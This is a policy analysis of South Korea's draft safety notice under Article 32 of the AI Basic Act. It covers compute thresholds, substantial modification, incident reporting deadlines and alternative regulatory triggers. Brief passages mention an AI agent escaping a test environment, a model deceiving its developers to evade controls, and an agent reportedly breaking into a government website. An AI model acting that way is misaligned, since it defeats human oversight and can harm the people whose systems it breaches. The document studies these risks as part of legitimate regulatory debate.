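The ministry also rewrote the definition of risk. BKL reported that the 2025 draft defined it as the technically foreseeable possibility that using an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety. Article 2 of the new draft, as quoted in the Korean version of BSA's comments, defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights across the whole AI lifecycle. The quoted wording does not limit risk to foreseeable cases.

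The reference to the lifecycle matters for accidents during development. Under the older wording, a developer could argue that an AI agent's escape from a test environment was not a risk of "use", because no customer was using the agent yet. That argument is much harder to make under the new definition.

Removing the foreseeability requirement probably affects risk assessment less than incident reporting, because nobody can assess a risk they cannot foresee. The draft defines a safety incident partly as a risk that has materialised, so a developer could no longer avoid reporting an incident by showing that nobody had predicted it.

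### Counting the compute

An operator first has to work out whether its AI has reached 10^26 FLOP. Article 3(2) of the draft counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". The operator may exclude computation that did not contribute substantially to improving the AI's capabilities.

The broad starting point settles some questions that the decree's threshold leaves open. Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, most likely including what a model uses to generate answers for grading. Compute used to generate synthetic training data probably counts too.

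Preparing data rarely adds much to the compute total. Suppose a developer runs a filter with one billion parameters over 50 trillion tokens to remove poor text. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the filter uses 2 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^13, or 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. Generating text with a large model takes more compute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes ten trillion tokens of training data, it uses about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or two percent of the threshold, which could matter to a developer already close to it.

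The exclusion is harder to apply. If a training run crashes and the developer restarts from a saved copy, the developer can clearly leave out the lost work because it contributed nothing. It is less clear whether a developer can leave out trial runs, such as dozens of small models trained to choose the settings for a large one and then discarded. None of that computation shaped the final parameters, but the final model would have been worse without it. The draft refers to the *actual* improvement of the AI, which seems to favour counting only the computation that went into the model itself.

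A developer might exclude the computation used for safety training. The Korean text uses a word closer to "performance" than "capabilities", and teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests arguably does not improve its performance. Excluding this computation would be sensible, because extra safety work should not bring a model under the safety duties, though safety training usually uses little computation.

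The measuring methods in the ministry's guideline differ in whether they count failed runs. Hardware logs record every hour the chips ran, so an operator that uses them has to subtract the failed runs. The six-times formula counts only the tokens in the successful run. With a gap of almost 30 percent, like the one for SK Telecom's A.X K1, a model at 8 × 10^25 by the formula could be at about 1.04 × 10^26 by the logs, and two honest developers could disagree about whether the same model meets the threshold.

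BSA wants the ministry to define "substantial contribution". This would be easy, since a short list of examples covering crashed runs, abandoned models and trial runs would settle most cases. The ministry could put the list in the guideline, which already covers the components of the calculation and is easier to update. But it would be better to put at least the main rule in the binding text, because the operator makes the calculation itself and benefits from every exclusion.

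### When another company pushes a model past the threshold

Suppose Firm A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Firm B licenses the model and fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^25:

9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

The fine-tuned model is five percent over the threshold. Under Article 3(1) of the draft, the Article 32 duties fall on the developer of covered AI and on any operator that turns AI into covered AI through a "substantial modification". Firm A has none of these duties because its own model is still below the threshold. Firm B, which supplied a seventh of the compute, has all of them if its fine-tuning counts as substantial and the new model meets the decree's other two conditions.

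Firm B could try to use the exclusion, but it would need to remove more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP from the total, a third of its own fine-tuning compute. It might well manage that if it abandoned its first attempt halfway through and started again.

Firm B might also not know that it has crossed the threshold. It has records of the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP it used itself, but Firm A may never have published a figure. If Firm A used 8 × 10^25, the total is 9.5 × 10^25 and nobody has any duties. An outsider can rarely estimate training compute precisely enough to tell whether the total is above the threshold, so Firm B would have to ask Firm A for its figure before signing the license.

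Fine-tuning on this scale is unusual. At 9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for 19 days and cost about nine million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 25,000 times less. A company doing that would cross the threshold only if the base model's training compute was already just below it.

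This is a partial answer to BSA's complaint that "substantial modification" has no definition. BSA worries that businesses could trigger Article 32 by routine fine-tuning or by adapting a model for a particular application. Compute alone will rarely cause that, but the condition about broad and serious effects could. For example, a film scenery generator already above 10^26 FLOP may fall outside Article 32 because it endangers nobody. A company that adapts it to read medical scans for a national hospital network could bring it within the decree's conditions with very little extra compute. That company would need to know whether its work was "substantial", which it could not determine from the draft.

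The clearest example in the existing guideline, retraining at least a third of the parameters, is a poor test because it could include trivial changes and miss important ones. Ordinary full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, even if it takes only an afternoon and changes each one slightly. Other common methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on, which can alter a model's behavior just as much.

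The European Commission measures compute instead. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Firm B used a sixth, so it would fall well short. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure may compare its own compute with a third of the legal threshold. A similar rule in Korea would set that limit at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Firm B could check from its own records whether it had exceeded it.

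BSA's more serious objection is that Firm B would have to account for a model whose training data and test results it may never have seen. BSA wants Firm B to be responsible only for the risks of its own modification.

Counting the two companies' compute together makes sense because a developer could otherwise stop at 9 × 10^25, let an affiliate finish the training, and sell a model above the threshold that nobody had to assess. BSA's proposal would have a similar effect even if nobody planned to avoid the law. Firm A would have no duties, Firm B would have duties only for its addition, and nobody would be responsible for the risks from the first six-sevenths of the compute.

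Firm B can also find out more than BSA claims. Most tests for dangerous abilities work on the finished model. For example, a company can test whether a model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent by questioning it, without seeing the training data. It would be fairer to make Firm B test the whole model as it now stands, without making it document or justify Firm A's training decisions. Article 32 could support that reading, since nobody can sensibly mitigate a decision that another company made a year earlier, but the notice would have to state it explicitly.

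The Korean draft does not require Firm A to share what it knows. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models give technical information to companies that build systems on them. Firm A would also have its own safety duties there, because 9 × 10^25 is nine times the European threshold. California's SB 53 is closer to the Korean draft because it counts the compute used in later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run. However, a modifying company with less than $500 million in annual revenue would have the lighter set of duties under SB 53.

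Under the guideline, a Korean bank that uses a covered American model to assess loans might take on the developer's duties. But the draft, as BSA describes it, applies to an operator whose modification brings AI into scope. The bank's model was already in scope, so the duties would stay with the developer. If the ministry intends this, it should correct the guideline, because BSA notes that the draft does not explain how it interacts with the existing guidance.

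### Assessing and reducing the risks

An operator whose AI is covered has to identify the ways the AI could cause harm. The 2025 drafts covered bias, misuse, autonomy and lack of transparency as well as technical faults, according to Baker Botts. For a general-purpose chatbot, the list would probably start with helping people make weapons or attack computer systems, giving harmful advice to vulnerable users, and exceeding its instructions when acting as an agent.

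The draft's definition of risk then requires the operator to consider both likelihood and severity. This is standard practice in risk management and works well for common harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, its developer can measure the rate, estimate the injuries, and check whether a change has helped. The approach works badly for rare catastrophes, because nobody has good data on how likely a model is to help cause an epidemic, and a small error in the estimate can move the risk from the bottom of the list to the top. Developers usually deal with this by testing for the ability itself, such as by having biologists try to get a working protocol out of the model.

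The ministry's guideline on Article 32 includes advice on red-teaming. On 7 July 2026, the ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a separate guide to red-teaming for AI security. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it sets out targets in four layers. Because the guide deals with security, it would help more with attacks on a model than with bad advice from the model.

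Operators can reduce a risk through further training, filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use a feature, or a delayed release. BKL described the duties in the 2025 draft as minimum duties to eliminate or mitigate foreseeable risks and prepare for accidents. Neither BKL's summary nor BSA's comments on the new draft mention a level of risk that is too high for release. Under the ministry's guideline for high-impact AI, operators are at least to bring risks down to an "acceptable level", though they would still have to decide what that is.

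The operator then needs people and procedures to monitor the system after release. Baker Botts found that the 2025 drafts called for real-time monitoring, a defined set of severity levels, and the ability to stop or roll back a release that causes problems. After an incident, the operator should tell users where appropriate, investigate, and update its list of known risks and its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to run. A company that publishes its model's parameters can do very little of this once other people run their own copies.

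### Reporting a safety incident

Under Article 2(4) of the draft, a safety incident is a case in which a risk actually materialises, or serious harm to public safety arises, because of a malfunction of the AI or a similar cause. Article 8(3) then requires three reports to the ministry:

1. a notice that the incident has occurred, within 24 hours of learning of it
2. a report on the initial response, within 7 days of that notice
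3. a report on the results, within 15 days of the notice, with the cause, the scale of the harm, follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence

If a developer learns of an incident at nine in the morning on 1 March and sends the notice exactly a day later, the report on its response is due on 9 March and the report on results on 17 March. If it had sent the notice on 1 March, both deadlines would have been a day earlier.

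The legal basis for these reports is open to argument. Article 32 mentions only "the results" of an operator's safety work, not reports on individual incidents. The ministry could argue that an incident report is one of those results, or a method of carrying out the monitoring duty. An operator could reply that a notice may explain a duty but not create one. Operators may have a reason to challenge this rule because it adds work, unlike the decree's extra conditions, which only reduce the number of companies covered.

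#### What counts as an incident

BSA argues that operators cannot tell which events they would have to report. The weakest part of this argument is its question about whether an infringement of a person's body requires physical harm, because the Korean definition refers to the "safety of life and body", a familiar legal phrase that appears in the Act itself. But it is still unclear how bad an injury has to be to require a report.

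Fundamental rights are a bigger problem because, as BSA points out, the Korean constitution protects many of them, including equality, privacy, honour, property and the freedom to choose an occupation. Suppose a chatbot malfunctions and tells a user that a named shopkeeper was convicted of fraud. That arguably infringes the shopkeeper's honour. If so, a risk has materialised and the developer has 24 hours to tell the ministry. A chatbot with millions of users might produce several such cases a day.

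BSA accepts at one point that the draft clearly sets a high threshold of severity, but later warns that operators would have to report every risk that materialises, however minor. The later reading fits the text better, because the word "serious" applies only to public safety, and operators consider severity when measuring a risk but are given no minimum. BSA wants the ministry to list specific harms, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would fix the problem, though a list limited to those three would leave out mass surveillance or large-scale discrimination, which can harm many people without injuring anyone.

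BSA's prediction that operators would assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report is less convincing. The draft's definition of an incident depends on its general definition of risk, not on which risks the operator chose to assess, so an operator would still have to report an incident involving a risk it had left out.

The draft may also be too narrow to cover deliberate misuse. It requires a malfunction "or a similar cause", and the Korean word for malfunction suggests a fault or breakdown. If a criminal uses a model that is working properly to plan a poisoning, probably nothing has malfunctioned. The ministry could argue that the model's safeguards failed, but that works only if the criminal had to trick the model into answering. The final notice should mention deliberate misuse, since it is one of the main reasons for regulating the most capable models.

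The definition also leaves out near misses. It does not cover the theft of a model's parameters if the thieves have not yet used them, because no harm to life or rights has occurred. Nor does it cover an agent that escapes from a test and is caught before it does damage, even though the existing guideline counts loss of control as a safety incident.

#### Definitions in the EU, California and New York

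The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European definition therefore also covers fundamental rights, but only when a specific legal obligation is breached. The false story about the shopkeeper would count only if it breached such an obligation.

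California's list of "critical safety incidents" is shorter and mostly concerns physical harm. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of a model's parameters if it causes death, injury or property damage, and loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. The last item on the list, deception by a model, requires no actual harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The Korean draft would not require developers to report such deception.

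New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, and the two definitions are now broadly similar. Of the four definitions, the one in the Korean draft covers the widest range of everyday harm to individuals and probably the narrowest range of warning signs in a model's behavior.

#### The deadlines compared

BSA calls the 24-hour deadline out of step with the EU and California. For the EU, it cites Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, a category much like Korea's high-impact AI. The closer comparison is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines in its safety and security chapter. In its announcement of a Korean guide to the code, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), Korea AISI warns that companies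 that do not follow the code may find it harder to prove compliance. The European AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, draft notice | 24 hours after learning of the incident | 7 days and 15 days after the first report |
| EU, Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
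| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | As the investigation requires |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No fixed deadline |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |

BSA is right that the Korean deadline is the strictest. California also sets a 24-hour deadline, but only for emergencies. The Korean draft would apply the same deadline to the shopkeeper's case as well as to a death.

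The 24-hour deadline has precedents in cybersecurity law. Korea has required online service providers to report hacking within 24 hours since August 2024, and the EU's NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month. For personal data, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) gives a longer Korean deadline of 72 hours, which applies to breaches that affect at least 1,000 people, sensitive information or a system that outsiders have hacked. The ministry seems to have taken its approach from the rules for security incidents, where the first report is usually a few lines long. BSA's account lists detailed contents only for the final report, so a developer could probably meet the 24-hour deadline by stating what happened and whom to call.

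A recent Australian case supports early reporting. OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website, ZDNet Korea reported. The government judged that it had received too little information, and its plans for new legislation include mandatory incident reports. When reporting is voluntary, the company decides how much the government learns. Whether the Korean draft would cover a similar intrusion depends on what the agent did. Reading citizens' records would infringe their privacy, but no risk would clearly have materialised if the agent only reached pages that anyone could read.

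BSA has the better case on the final report. A developer can usually find the cause of a server failure within 15 days, but finding out why a neural network behaved as it did is much harder, and the repair may require weeks of new training and testing. The developer could restrict or withdraw the model within 15 days but might still not know the cause. BSA asks for a final report "as soon as practicable", which would let a slow company postpone it indefinitely. The EU code avoids both problems by counting the final deadline from the day the incident is resolved and requiring regular updates until then.

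#### When the clock starts, and for whom

Under the draft, the 24 hours start when the operator becomes aware of an incident. BSA asks whether this means suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation, and wants the ministry to choose confirmation. That would reward companies that investigate slowly. Korean privacy law has moved the other way. According to Chambers, an amendment of February 2026 requires data handlers to tell the people affected when a breach is merely possible. A standard of reasonable belief seems the best compromise. In the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours started when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened.

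BSA also objects that the draft does not identify who in the supply chain has to report, and that a developer may never hear about an accident at a customer's site. The deadline already protects such a developer because it starts only when the developer learns of the accident. But a customer that sees an accident, such as a hospital or bank, has no duty under Article 32 to tell the developer or the ministry unless it operates covered AI itself. Developers could use their contracts to require customers to report incidents, and a good risk management system would include this.

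BSA's last request on incidents is that operators be allowed to use their existing procedures, such as those based on the US NIST Cybersecurity Framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 27035. The ministry should have little trouble accepting this for security incidents, since its 2025 drafts already referred to American, European and Korean standards. These frameworks would not help much when a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, because that kind of error doesn't involve an attack.

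### Submitting the results

Article 32(2) requires an operator to submit a report even if nothing goes wrong, separately from any incident report. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft made this report due three months after confirmation (apparently that the AI is covered), one month after a material change or a new risk, and once a year after that. BSA does not discuss these dates in its comments, so the August 2026 draft may have kept them.

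On that schedule, the ministry would often receive a developer's submission after the model's release. A developer that confirms its compute total on 1 February and releases the model on 1 March would not have to submit anything until 1 May. The ministry could not use a submission that late to prevent a dangerous release, which is consistent with the law giving it no power to approve models.

Reporting updates could burden developers more than the first report, since they now improve their models every few weeks. A jump in test scores like the one LG reported for K-EXAONE 2.5 would surely be a material change in a covered model, but it is unclear whether a minor update with slightly better scores would count. A cautious developer might report almost every month.

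The guideline covers how to document what the operator has done, what evidence to attach and how to submit it. Baker Botts advises companies to keep their records and expect to cooperate if the ministry wants to verify them. A large developer could take most of the submission's content from the safety framework it publishes under SB 53 and the documents it prepares for the EU. It would still need to calculate compute under the Korean rules and explain why the model meets the decree's other conditions. A foreign developer's domestic representative would then file the results.

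The draft does not settle whether the duties apply to models or systems, which affects how many submissions are required. BSA's request that they apply to models is its most persuasive, since reports on a hundred products built on the same model would repeat the same test results.

There is also a case for reporting on systems, because filters, user limits and monitoring belong to the system around a model, and people come to harm through systems. If a developer reported only on the model alone, it could leave out the safeguards that matter most in practice. The ministry could ask for one report per model that also covers the products the developer runs itself. Other companies' products would then stay outside Article 32 unless a substantial modification brought them in.

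### The request to wait

BSA asks the ministry not to finish the notice until the official review of the Act, which began in March 2026, has ended and the ministry has settled any amendments. In its December 2025 comments on the draft decree, BSA had already asked for a delay to Articles 31 to 36 as a whole. It now argues that companies would be preparing for rules that may soon change, that a fourth layer of text would make the law harder to follow, and that the draft assumes answers to questions the review is supposed to consider.

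The last reason is somewhat persuasive, because Article 3 of the draft depends on the compute threshold and the rule about substantial modification, and both are under review. BSA takes part in that review, so it naturally prefers to settle these questions there.

BSA's other reasons for a delay are weaker. The Act requires the minister to publish the methods for complying with Article 32, so the fourth layer is part of the law's design. Companies have had binding duties since January without binding instructions, and a delay would prolong the uncertainty that BSA complains about elsewhere in its comments. Few companies would waste much effort, because very few have models above 10^26 FLOP, and those companies already prepare similar documents for California and the EU. Most of BSA's members are software companies that adapt or use AI and would probably never fall under Article 32.

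The ministry has published no known reply to BSA. 박 reported that the science minister called in September for working brakes on AI risk, but the remark was general and did not mention the notice. The government has continued work on other rules during the review. In September it was revising its guideline on high-impact AI to make the criteria more specific, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026). It could also finish part of the notice before the review ends. If the review led the government to replace the compute threshold, the ministry would have to rewrite Article 3, but Article 8, which covers incident reports, would need few changes.

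## The 2026 review and the dispute over compute as the trigger

The review that BSA wants the ministry to wait for began at the end of March 2026, just over two months after the Act took effect. By early December, it had produced no known public proposal on Article 32. Meanwhile, think tanks, trade associations and researchers have argued about the article's central choice of using training compute to determine who has safety duties.

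### The study group and the drafting group

Jenny Lee (2026) reported in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* that the science ministry set up the review as a formal forum for industry, academics and civil society. According to Digital Today, the study group has more than 40 experts, recommended by academic societies, industry associations, civic groups and the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council on AI. They work in three subcommittees (academia and the legal system, industry, and civil society) and reconcile their views in plenary meetings. The plan was to identify problems in the first half of 2026 and work out solutions in the second.

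In September a drafting group began turning those discussions into statutory text. ZDNet Korea reports that the subcommittee heads take part, along with experts who go through the Act article by article. The National Information Society Agency, a government body, does the staff work. One of its officials said the group may write two or more versions of an article where opinion is sharply divided. The ministry planned to pursue the reforms in the fourth quarter, after consulting other agencies.

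It is unclear how much of the review concerns Article 32. BSA, which takes part in the review, treats the compute threshold and the rule on substantial modification as open questions. A ZDNet Korea headline from March also listed "safety" as up for revision, together with deployers and deepfakes, using the same Korean word for "safety" as Article 32's heading. The drafting group's known agenda also includes AI agents, "physical AI" such as robots, and the bills already before the National Assembly.

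The group is drafting changes to the Act, so it could propose removing compute from Article 32 or giving the minister the power to designate models. Changing the threshold number would only require amending the decree, which need not wait for the review.

Korean companies have put little pressure on the government to change the threshold. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests for changes. Those that the newspaper Busan Ilbo (2026) describes deal with AI for internal use, the definition of generative AI, and the division of duties between companies that build AI and companies that use it, and none of them would change the threshold.

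One of the 19 requests concerns Article 32, and it is the opposite of BSA's. The federation wants the ministry to finalize the safety notice quickly because companies cannot tell what to prepare. The notice had been out for consultation since July and was still unfinished on 29 October.

### The bills before the Assembly

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, by 안's count. 안's article describes eight of them, none of which would change the compute threshold or rewrite the duties in Article 32. Several concern training data, labels on AI output, or AI in public agencies. Another would add decisions about work assignments and personnel management to the high-impact category.

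Kim Sung-won's bill comes closest, because it would also let the state bring a model under supervision by designating it high-risk, apparently with no minimum compute. Kim Hyun's bill on agents would add safety duties that also don't seem to depend on training compute. Both bills would leave Article 32 unchanged and add separate rules.

### The case for compute

A developer can calculate from its training plan whether a model will cross the compute threshold, so it has the whole training run, usually months, to prepare its risk management. A trigger based on test results would not give it this advance notice.

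Compute is also less open to dispute than the decree's other two conditions. The method of counting matters only for a model close to 10^26, and of the models with usable estimates, only GPT-4.5 is close enough that its figure could plausibly be disputed.

Test results are easier to manipulate. A developer that wants a low score can choose easy tests, ask the questions badly or stop after one attempt. It is much harder to hide months of work by thousands of chips, at least from an inspector who can see the hardware logs. (The ministry has no routine access to those logs abroad, so this advantage is partly theoretical in Korea.)

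Because training above the threshold is expensive, a compute threshold also leaves most small companies exempt from the duties without the law having to define "small". A small company can still be covered if it builds on a model that is already just below the threshold.

Supporters of compute thresholds generally do not claim that compute measures danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend first using compute to select models for closer study, then using other evidence to decide what a developer must do. The Korean rule only partly follows this approach, because the ministry does not study the selected models more closely.

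### ITIF's case against it

*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, makes the most detailed case against the compute trigger. It asks the National Assembly to remove compute from Article 32. It mainly objects that compute measures the resources that go into a model, not what happens when people use it. ITIF also cites Stanford University researchers who argue that compute does not reliably predict real-world capabilities or risks.

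Its other objections are more specific:

- Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits language models may miss powerful vision models.
- Fine-tuning, or training with human feedback, can greatly increase a model's impact for little extra compute.
- Chips get faster and algorithms more efficient, so any fixed number soon goes out of date.

The last objection combines two problems with opposite remedies. Faster chips make 10^26 FLOP cheaper, so over time more companies cross the threshold, including some with unremarkable models, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

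ITIF treats the compute threshold as the whole test, but even the September 2025 draft decree had further criteria. One was that a model's effects be broad and serious. A harmless model above 10^26 FLOPs should fail that condition, which weakens ITIF's objection that the threshold captures harmless models. The further criteria don't extend the duties to risky models below the threshold.

ITIF would instead have Korea's AI Safety Institute test deployed models in sensitive fields such as health care and finance, track failures and publish the results. This is practical because the institute can test a released model without the developer's permission. But the institute would find a dangerous ability only after the public had access to it, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody can withdraw them.

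### How capable models stay below the line

Recent research supports ITIF on the missed models, although the numbers need some care.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is from Ho and colleagues (2024), working with Epoch AI. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modeling halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued from January 2026, a developer could match a 10^26 model of that month with an eighth of the compute two years later:

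10^26 ÷ 2^(24/8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

By January 2029 the figure would be about 4.4 × 10^24, roughly what LG is estimated to have used for K-EXAONE 2.0 this year. A company with LG's present resources could then use less than a twentieth of the threshold compute to build a model as capable as those Article 32 was written for.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 MIT study, gives a reason to doubt such a smooth extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. Their small-scale experiments and a survey of other innovations explained less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that gain grew with the size of the training run. Every large developer has already made this switch. Efficiency will probably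 keep improving, but a steady halving of the required compute every eight months is a less reliable basis for law than it appears.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, is a more immediate problem. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions generated by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning, that model solved only 47 percent.

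Distillation took very little compute, about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP if the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model trained on each twice. That is less than a sixty-thousandth of the Korean threshold. Training the starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft notice, the compute used to write the examples would probably also count toward the total, but it is doubtful that the compute used to train R1 would.

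Developers can also use compute when the model answers. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10^19 FLOP. They then extended the model's reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to end. On the same competition, its score rose from 50 to 57 percent. The gain is about two problems out of thirty, so its exact size means little, but the extra reasoning added nothing to the training total. The draft notice counts "training-related computation", which excludes the compute a model uses to answer customers.

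The Korean releases of 2026 support the same conclusion. LG's test scores jumped within weeks, and SK Telecom and Upstage trained larger models with less compute.

This evidence weakens the case for the threshold less than it first appears to. DeepSeek's small model needed a strong teacher model, and the companies with the most chips can use all of these techniques too. A distilled model tends to trail the best models by some months, so compute remains a decent guide to which developers are at the frontier. It is a poor guide to whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, because reaching that level takes less compute every year.

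Article 32 does not make clear which of these purposes it serves. The decree's condition about the most advanced technology fits a rule aimed at frontier models, while the condition about broad and serious effects fits a rule aimed at dangerous ones. The duties apply only if both conditions are met, so a dangerous model that was trained with less compute than the threshold and is no longer among the most advanced is excluded for both of those reasons.

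### The complaint that the rule binds nobody

Korean civic groups have the opposite complaint to ITIF's. When the ministry announced the draft decree in November 2025, they called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Sangeun Lee's article *S. Korea* (2025) in the business newspaper Hankyung. Most of their objections concerned high-impact AI. For example, the high-impact rules would probably not apply to the robot patrol dogs that Hyundai Steel had put in a plant, which critics saw as a way to watch workers. Hospitals, banks and employers that use AI would count only as users and have no duty to explain its role in their decisions.

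The criticism fits Article 32 even better than the rules it was aimed at. The government said in January that no model in the world met the criteria for the safety duties. Industry replied in the same dispute that regulation would hurt Korean competitiveness, but that argument is hard to apply to Article 32 because no Korean developer is close to meeting its criteria.

The ministry has always been open about wanting a light law. It presented the draft decree in September 2025 as "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The International Trade Administration still describes the ministry's approach in similar words. On this view, a threshold that covers no Korean company is working as intended.

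The ministry's case for minimal regulation justifies light duties better than it justifies the lack of information. The ministry could, consistent with that case, ask developers to report when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, with no further duty until 10^26. A developer would only have to file one short form, and none of the Korean models with compute estimates would require one. Officials would no longer have to rely on outside estimates for the largest foreign models.

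### What other triggers would cover

The table compares the current rule with its main alternatives, using compute estimates for the six Korean models of 2026 and the best-documented foreign models. It leaves out the decree's other two conditions, which could still exempt some of these models.

| Trigger | Korean models | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (present rule) | None | xAI; very likely OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
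| 10^25 FLOP | None | Adds Meta, for Llama 3.1; DeepSeek-V3 still below |
| 10^24 FLOP | All six | Adds DeepSeek |
| A tenth of the largest known run (5 × 10^25 on 2025 estimates) | None | xAI and OpenAI; Llama 3.1 just below |
| Capability test | Depends on the cut-off; LG's K-EXAONE among the likeliest | The leading American laboratories, perhaps DeepSeek |
| Ministerial designation | Any model the minister selects | Any model the minister selects |
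| $500 million in revenue, without compute | Those of SK Telecom and LG | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta; DeepSeek unclear |
| 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | None | As under the present rule, minus small laboratories |

#### A lower number

Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 would bring in many more foreign models but no Korean ones. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that figure worldwide by June 2025. The government would have to go well below the EU threshold to cover Korean developers, and it would then cover them almost all at once. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3 and probably K-EXAONE 2.0. At 10^24, Upstage's Solar Open 2 would also qualify, and a start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI. The ministry seems unlikely to go that low, because it is paying for these Korean models.

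#### A threshold that moves

Updating the threshold regularly requires deciding whether to raise or lower it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the threshold were instead set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far, the paper's median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with few staff would prefer this moving threshold. But it would rise as the frontier advances, so the rule would stop covering some models that are as dangerous as before.

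A regulator worried about algorithmic progress would instead lower the compute threshold every year, and would soon have to supervise a great many developers. The decree requires neither kind of review.

#### Capability tests

A capability test directly measures what a model can do, however the developer achieved it, so it would account for gains from distillation and extra thinking time. Japan seems to be moving towards this approach. On 11 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would put safety duties on operators of AI above a certain level of performance, with reports to the government and orders backed by penalties, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The main difficulty is choosing that level and the tests to measure it.

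Korea would also need access to the models. Kim Myung-joo, who heads the AI Safety Institute, told ZDNet Korea in November that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate their models. Kim wants the government to use diplomacy and new rules to secure access before models are released. The institute cannot approve or stop a release, and Kim said it could not do every evaluation itself. Testing AI agents is also getting more expensive, because they have to carry out long tasks repeatedly in a simulated environment.

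However, the institute has already assessed the models in the state's sovereign-AI competition, so a trigger based on its tests would be easiest to apply to LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and hardest to apply to the foreign laboratories with the most capable models. Korea could avoid this by making developers test their own models and report the scores, but it would then rely on companies that benefit from low scores to report honestly.

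#### Designation by the minister

Designation by the state, as in Kim Sung-won's bill, is the most flexible option. The state could designate a small model that is unusually good at hacking, or leave out a very large one that only generates images of scenery. Designation would also prevent developers from quietly deciding that their own models are exempt.

Designation could be used arbitrarily or politically. The science ministry promotes Korean models and would be slow to designate one, while an American company that it did designate could readily complain of discrimination. The law would need published criteria and a right of appeal. Designation works better as a supplement to a compute threshold, as in the EU, than as a replacement for one. Using both would answer most of ITIF's objections about missed models, though BSA would probably dislike the discretion this gives the ministry.

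#### The size of the developer

New York's revenue test applies in addition to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so adding such a test in Korea would only reduce the number of companies with duties. It would mainly exempt young laboratories with plenty of investment but few customers, which are not obviously safer than developers with more revenue.

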